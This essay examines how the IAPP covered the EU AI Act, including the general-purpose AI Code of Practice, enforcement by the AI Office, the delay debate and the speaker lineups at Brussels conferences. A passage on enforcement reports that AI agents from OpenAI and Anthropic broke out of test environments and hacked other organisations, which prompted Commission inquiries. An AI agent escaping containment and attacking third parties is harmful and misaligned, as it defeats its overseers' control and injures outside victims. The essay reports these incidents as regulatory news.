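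The Code has three chapters. Under the transparency chapter, a company that signs the Code records information about its model on a standard form, and an authority requesting certain parts must state its legal basis. Under the copyright chapter, the company promises not to bypass paywalls when collecting data and to keep its web crawlers off sites known for piracy. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories with such models must define which risks they would accept, describe their security measures and estimate when their models might exceed their highest risk tiers.

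Andrews reports that a group of members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who helped lead the negotiations on the Act, accused the Commission of allowing late changes to the Code that removed public transparency measures and weakened risk assessment. They objected that the Parliament had no say in the changes, while most providers had reportedly seen the full final draft. Axel Voss, another member of the group, said the Code narrowed the Act and created legal uncertainty. Benifei also told the IAPP that the final text kept important protections for copyright and fundamental rights, and that companies had won enough concessions to have "no excuse not to uphold the Code".

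Boniface de Champris of the Computer & Communications Industry Association called the Code too prescriptive and said it went beyond the Act and would leave signatories with a heavier burden. De Champris accepted that the drafters had streamlined the safety measures, but thought the rules on copyright complaints and opt-outs had got worse, and asked for more time. Marco Leto Barone of the Information Technology Industry Council was more cautious, saying that companies would have to judge whether the Code was workable and asking for clear guidelines.

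The members of the European Parliament have the stronger point in practice, although a voluntary code cannot narrow or extend the Act, whose legal duties are the same whether or not a company signs. The Commission says in its guidelines that it will focus on whether signatories follow the Code, so it is less likely to check measures that the drafters removed. The industry complaint about burden is weaker because a company can decline to sign, though it must then show by other means how it complies and can expect more requests for information.

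Andrews's story is good reporting. It quotes both camps, although it only paraphrases the campaigners who thought the drafters too deferential to technology companies. It also distinguishes the Code from the guidelines, which the Commission had not yet published. *General-purpose AI models*, an analysis by Mätzler and Jokic that the IAPP published soon afterwards, conflates the two. In the part open to non-members, they write that the Commission published the Code on 10 July "to clarify key concepts", and so met its obligation under Article 96(1).

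That sentence describes the guidelines, in which the Commission cites Article 96(1) as their legal basis and Article 56 as the basis for codes of practice. The Commission published the guidelines on 18 July, and its *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) confirms that it had received the Code from the independent experts on 10 July. The slip may have come from editing, since the headline of the analysis correctly refers to guidelines. Still, a reader could think that the Code decides who has duties under the Act. Mätzler and Jokic also say that people often call AI systems "agents", but nobody would use that word for a spam filter, which is an AI system.

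Both authors work for Prighter, which Mätzler founded. The firm is best known for acting as the EU representative that the GDPR requires of many companies based outside the EU. Article 54 creates a similar role for foreign providers of AI models, so the subject is close to the firm's business. The IAPP labels the article as contributed and names the firm beside it, but readers won't see the connection unless they know what Prighter sells.

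### Signatories and enforcement

The Commission and the member states' AI Board have since confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. The Commission had listed 28 signatories in April, but the names that disappeared belong to small organisations. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes Meta as the most prominent developer outside the Code.

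Lee and Chaudhry's section on dates gives the start of the duties but not the later start of enforcement, in August 2026. Besides imposing fines, the Commission can now demand information, test a model, order a provider to reduce risks and, in extreme cases, have a model withdrawn from the market.

Christoph doubts that the AI Office has enough staff and cites the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended that the office have at least 160 people supervising these models by 2030. The European Commission played down the change beforehand in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, where it described informal technical talks with providers as its "first tool of choice".

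The AI Office still turned to formal powers quickly. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that it sent its first formal requests on 24 August. The IAPP published this analysis on 2 December 2026, and most of it is again only for members. Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* adds that the requests went to more than 30 providers. The Code has fewer signatories than that, so the AI Office must also have written to companies that have not signed it.

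OpenAI and Anthropic present a more serious test. Their AI agents broke out of test environments in the summer of 2026 and hacked other organisations. In September a Commission spokesman said it was time for providers "to get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission then asked both companies how many incidents there had been, whether these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Formal investigations could open in December or January, but on 6 December *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted the Commission as still assessing the replies.

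Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, because they happened during testing and the Act exempts research. Lee and Chaudhry write that the Act "only regulates AI models that are placed on the EU market", which would favour the companies. But they also note that providers must assess systemic risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use, and the Commission's guidelines extend that duty back to the start of the main training run. The exemption covers research before a model reaches the market, so the answer may depend largely on whether the companies were testing models they already sold in the EU.

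## Reporting, commentary and meetings in Brussels

The IAPP also covers the AI Act as news. It publishes a free weekly newsletter, the Europe Data Protection Digest, and holds conferences in Brussels and Dublin where regulators speak to the people they regulate. Isabelle Roccia, who heads the Brussels office, has covered the Act in the newsletter's column, "A view from Brussels", since it was being negotiated.

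### The Brussels office and lobbying

According to the IAPP's staff profile, Isabelle Roccia's job is to engage with industry leaders, policymakers, regulators and civil society, and to act as the association's "public voice" in Europe. In May 2023, for example, Roccia discussed the Act on the BBC's morning news. Unlike this role, Roccia's earlier job at BSA, the software trade association, involved developing and promoting policy positions for the industry.

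Lobbying differs from meeting policymakers in that it means asking them to write a rule in a particular way. BSA does this openly. Drawing on its member companies' experience, it argued in comments on the GDPR that it was too early to revise the law's text. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), a think tank whose president spoke at the IAPP's 2026 congress, has also lobbied on general-purpose AI, urging the AI Office in a response to make sure that the Code of Practice was "not prescriptive" (CIPL, 2024).

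No such submission by the IAPP on the AI Act has been found. In *Notes from the IAPP Europe*, a sister column, Pliauškaitė instead encouraged readers to send their own views to open EU consultations, and later compared others' responses to one of them.

Records of meetings are weak evidence for the same conclusion. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, was a rapporteur for the Digital Omnibus on AI, which means he steered it through the Parliament. MP of the Week's *Michael McNamara* (2026) lists 187 meetings he had declared by June 2026, 19 of them as rapporteur on that law. He met OpenAI, Adobe, IBM and the Civil Liberties Union for Europe about it, but the IAPP is not named. However, two entries have no name, and Transparency International EU's *Who really has the EU's ear?* notes that members do not always log an organisation under its official name.

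The EU's Transparency Register, where organisations declare their lobbying, would not settle the matter either. Dataharvest's *Investigating EU lobbying* (2025) describes it as voluntary, with weak sanctions and mostly self-declared data, so an organisation can lobby without appearing in it. A better reason to doubt that companies use the IAPP as a lobbyist is that they hardly need one. OpenAI and Adobe, which both have people on the advisory board of the IAPP's AI Governance Center, went to McNamara themselves.

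The IAPP's one request is for clarity. In GRIP's interview *IAPP EU Data Protection Congress 2025*, Roccia said that the association was policy neutral but would "encourage clarity that empowers people to do their job". In 2025 the lack of clarity was also the main argument for delaying the Act, so the request was less neutral than it sounds, even though almost everyone wants clear rules.

### From the negotiations to the first duties

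In the May 2023 column, Roccia described how the European Parliament wanted to change the Commission's proposal by adding rules for foundation models, as people then called general-purpose models, and narrowing the exceptions for facial recognition. Members had tabled over 5,000 amendments. All of this came from public proceedings. Roccia expected "very intense" trilogues, the closed negotiations between Parliament, Council and Commission, and was right, since the negotiators needed two very long sessions to reach agreement on 8 December.

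The IAPP followed those sessions from outside. The Privacy Advisor Podcast (2023), the IAPP's own programme, turned to Luca Bertuzzi, a journalist at Euractiv, for an account of them. The IAPP probably would not have needed a reporter to explain how the text came about if it had helped shape it, although it might not have advertised its access either.

Roccia's reporting has been more reliable on substance than on dates. In December 2023, Roccia expected the remaining formal steps to end by late April 2024 at the latest, barring a political breakdown. There was no breakdown, but the Council didn't adopt the Act until 21 May, and the text appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July. The delay mattered to readers because the Act's deadlines run from its entry into force, which follows publication.

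The final draft of the AI Act leaked in January 2024, months before the official text existed. The IAPP responded with a public discussion on 26 January, which it announced in *LinkedIn Live session to dissect full EU AI Act text* (2024). The panel included Kai Zenner, who runs the office of Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament.

By April the concern had shifted to enforcement. After attending the IAPP's Washington conference, Roccia reported that companies and regulators alike were struggling to see how the EU's new digital laws fitted together, and described the "disorienting effect of not knowing when we will know". The same column correctly reported that Italy's data protection authority had asked to supervise the Act. Italy later gave that job to its cybersecurity and digital agencies, so a company expecting to deal with the data protection authority would have prepared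 for the wrong regulator.

The first duties began to apply in February 2025. That spring, Roccia counted up to 60 guidelines, templates, standards and other documents that the AI Office might have to produce, and wrote that the Code of Practice should be ready by 2 May "in theory". It arrived in July. Roccia also reported heavy criticism of how the Code was being written, including a general perception that the technology industry had watered it down. The column named none of the critics, so readers could not tell how many people shared this view.

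### The 2025 debate on a pause

By early summer 2025, the Act's high-risk duties were about a year away, and the technical standards that companies needed were late. In June, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, declined to rule out postponing parts of the Act if standards and guidelines were not ready. In an IAPP column in early July, Roccia reported that she had since promised a decision by late August, "turning rumors into real prospects".

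Roccia wrote that supporters of a delay wanted legal certainty before the rules applied, while opponents thought a pause would politicise a technical process when many organisations were already building their AI governance programmes. The column names no opponent of a pause. It quotes one lobbyist by name, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl of the industry association DIGITALEUROPE, but she was discussing the postponement of a different law, the Data Act.

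Both arguments against a delay concern good administration and business planning. The column leaves out the most obvious objection, that people whom an AI system turns down for a job or a loan would wait longer for protection. Rights groups strongly opposed a delay. In *Digital Omnibus Simplification Must Not Be Tool for Deregulation*, published in October 2025, the Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties) wanted the Commission to reject calls to "stop the clock" outright.

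On 4 July a Commission spokesman said there would be no pause. The Commission nevertheless proposed a delay on 19 November, and the delay became law in July 2026. Roccia was right to take the possibility of a delay seriously, and identified the reason legislators later gave for it. The August date, which came from Virkkunen, was wrong.

The IAPP covered the next stage better. Hordern and Roccia's *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, written for a session at the IAPP's 2026 summit, set out the positions of the Council, the Parliament and the EU's data protection bodies side by side, with the date of each. The comparison showed that the Council and the Parliament already agreed on the new high-risk dates, so the delay was close to certain. They still differed over when to ban AI that makes intimate images without consent. The Parliament wanted the ban to apply from August 2026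 and the Council from February 2027, and the final law set a date in between. The data protection bodies opposed loosening the duty on AI literacy, but the final law loosened it.

The slides also gave 1 August 2026 as the expected date for the amendments to take effect, which was five days too late. The slides did not include the positions of companies or campaigners.

### The conferences

More than 3,000 people attended the Europe Data Protection Congress in Brussels in November 2024. Didier Reynders, then the EU's justice commissioner, opened it. AI took up so much of the programme that Reynders (2024), in *IAPP Europe Data Protection Congress 2024*, called the congress more than a "data protection event".

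Kilian Gross, who headed the Commission's unit for AI policy coordination, presented the new AI Office there. *IAPP Europe Data Protection Congress 2024* (2024), a summary by lawyers at Orrick, reports that the office wanted a cooperative approach and hoped to learn from companies which parts of the Act needed clarifying. This did not commit the Commission to leniency, and less than two years later the AI Office was sending formal requests for information.

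Speakers at the same congress worried that the first rules would apply in February 2025 before any guidelines existed. The prohibitions did apply from 2 February, and the Commission published its guidelines two days later. Speakers also complained about the number of authorities. One panelist counted nine in Ireland alone with some responsibility for AI, and others said that data protection authorities already found it hard to agree among themselves.

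The IAPP's AI governance conference in Dublin in May 2025 had a more practical programme. Niamh Smyth, the Irish minister responsible for AI, told attendees that "AI governance is not an obstacle to AI development" and that the public would not trust AI without safeguards. Roccia reported that Ireland was considering a central supervisory authority. Dale Sunderland, one of Ireland's data protection commissioners, said that it made "no sense" to treat the AI Act and the GDPR as entirely separate matters, according to the IAPP's *EU AI literacy not a far jump for established privacy professionals*. This was welcome news for an audience trained in the GDPR and for the IAPP, which sells that training, but it was the opinion of only one data protection regulator.

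Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Akara, an Irish robotics company, also spoke in Dublin about where to start with AI governance. Roccia noted that attention was shifting from existential risks to nearer ones, such as job losses. The hacking incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic a year later were closer to the first kind of risk.

A panel at the November 2025 Brussels congress discussed who regulates the AI Act, a question that had bothered the speakers a year earlier. The IAPP's *Who is Regulating the AI Act?* lists three officials on the panel: Ignasi Belda, head of AESIA, Spain's new AI agency; Sarah Lacoche, head of the French authority for competition, consumer affairs and fraud control; and Anu Talus, chair of the European Data Protection Board. The IAPP advertised the session as a chance to hear from "those who will be enforcing the AI Act". That description fits Talus least well,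 because the Board does not enforce the Act, though some of its member authorities will.

The Commission proposed the delay on the first day of the congress, which was awkward for the panel that met the next morning to discuss how to enforce the Act.

### The guidelines on the GDPR and the AI Act

In June 2026 the IAPP returned to Dublin, where Gintarė Pažereckaitė, a legal officer at the European Data Protection Board, spoke about the joint guidelines that the Board and the Commission were drafting. In that week's column, Roccia wrote that a first draft could come soon and the final version by the end of the year.

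Pažereckaitė said that an organisation that needs a fundamental rights impact assessment under the AI Act will most likely need a data protection impact assessment too, but that the reverse is not always true. The guidelines might let an organisation cover both in one document. An Irish public hospital that uses AI to rank job applicants, for example, could then do one combined assessment. The hospital would be unwise to rely on this before the guidelines are final, because the Board had not adopted them and a legal officer's remarks do not bind the Board.

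*AI Act and GDPR Interplay*, the slides from the session, raised another difficulty, which was that the guidelines might be finished before the laws they explain stopped changing. The Digital Omnibus on AI took effect the following month, but a second Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR, was still a proposal in November. If it passes, the Board and the Commission may have to revise their guidelines soon after adopting them.

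### The 2026 congress and the test of neutrality

For 2026 the IAPP dropped "Data Protection" from the name of its Brussels congress and held it from 16 to 19 November. The Global Privacy Assembly, the worldwide body of data protection authorities, met in the city on the same days. In *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*, Duball quotes Michael McGrath, the EU commissioner for justice and consumer protection, defending the Commission's plans to simplify its digital laws: "Simplification for the European Commission does not mean deregulation." Liberties had disputed this claim a year earlier. Hordern and Roccia had also put "Simplification, not deregulation" on a slide about the mood in Brussels, but did not mention that anyone disagreed.

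The IAPP promises to "showcase a broad spectrum of voices" in the introduction to its list of about 200 speakers. The list is broad in some ways. More than thirty speakers came from data protection authorities, including those of Benin and Japan, and the philosopher Carissa Véliz gave a keynote on how powerful people use predictions to dominate others.

Companies also sent many speakers, including five from Google and three each from Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Only a handful came from groups that speak for the public, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, and two children's organisations, the 5Rights Foundation and e-Enfance. The list includes nobody from a trade union or general consumer organisation, although recruitment and credit scoring are among the Act's main high-risk uses. It includes five Commission officials but nobody from the AI Office,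 which was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic at the time.

Who chairs the agenda may explain part of this. The IAPP names nine chairs, who come from companies such as IBM, SAS and AB InBev, from law firms and from consultancies. The IAPP also invites people to propose sessions, and a law firm can spare a partner for two days in Brussels more easily than a small charity can spare its director.

The IAPP would probably answer that it exists for people who do compliance work, so its programme is mostly about their problems. The Grant Thornton sheet calls the association a "big tent" for differing views. The columns partly support this description. Early in 2024 Roccia reported that civil society groups disagreed sharply with the Commission over enforcement of the GDPR, and later that year summarised submissions on the GDPR from industry and civil society.

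That is a fair defence of the claim that the IAPP takes no side on what the law should be, but the coverage is still unbalanced. The events and columns mostly present the Act as a task for organisations, and much less often as a protection for the people affected by AI.

Roccia's choice of what to report from the 2026 congress is a good example. *IAPP Europe Congress 2026*, from the German blog Dr. Datenschutz, has a headline about AI agents running wild and describes companies struggling to keep track of the agents they use. Roccia does not mention agents, but lists a "wave of AI-powered data subject access requests" among the known problems facing organisations and regulators. People use these requests to find out what data an organisation holds about them. Answering thousands of them is a burden, but the GDPR gives people the right to send them.
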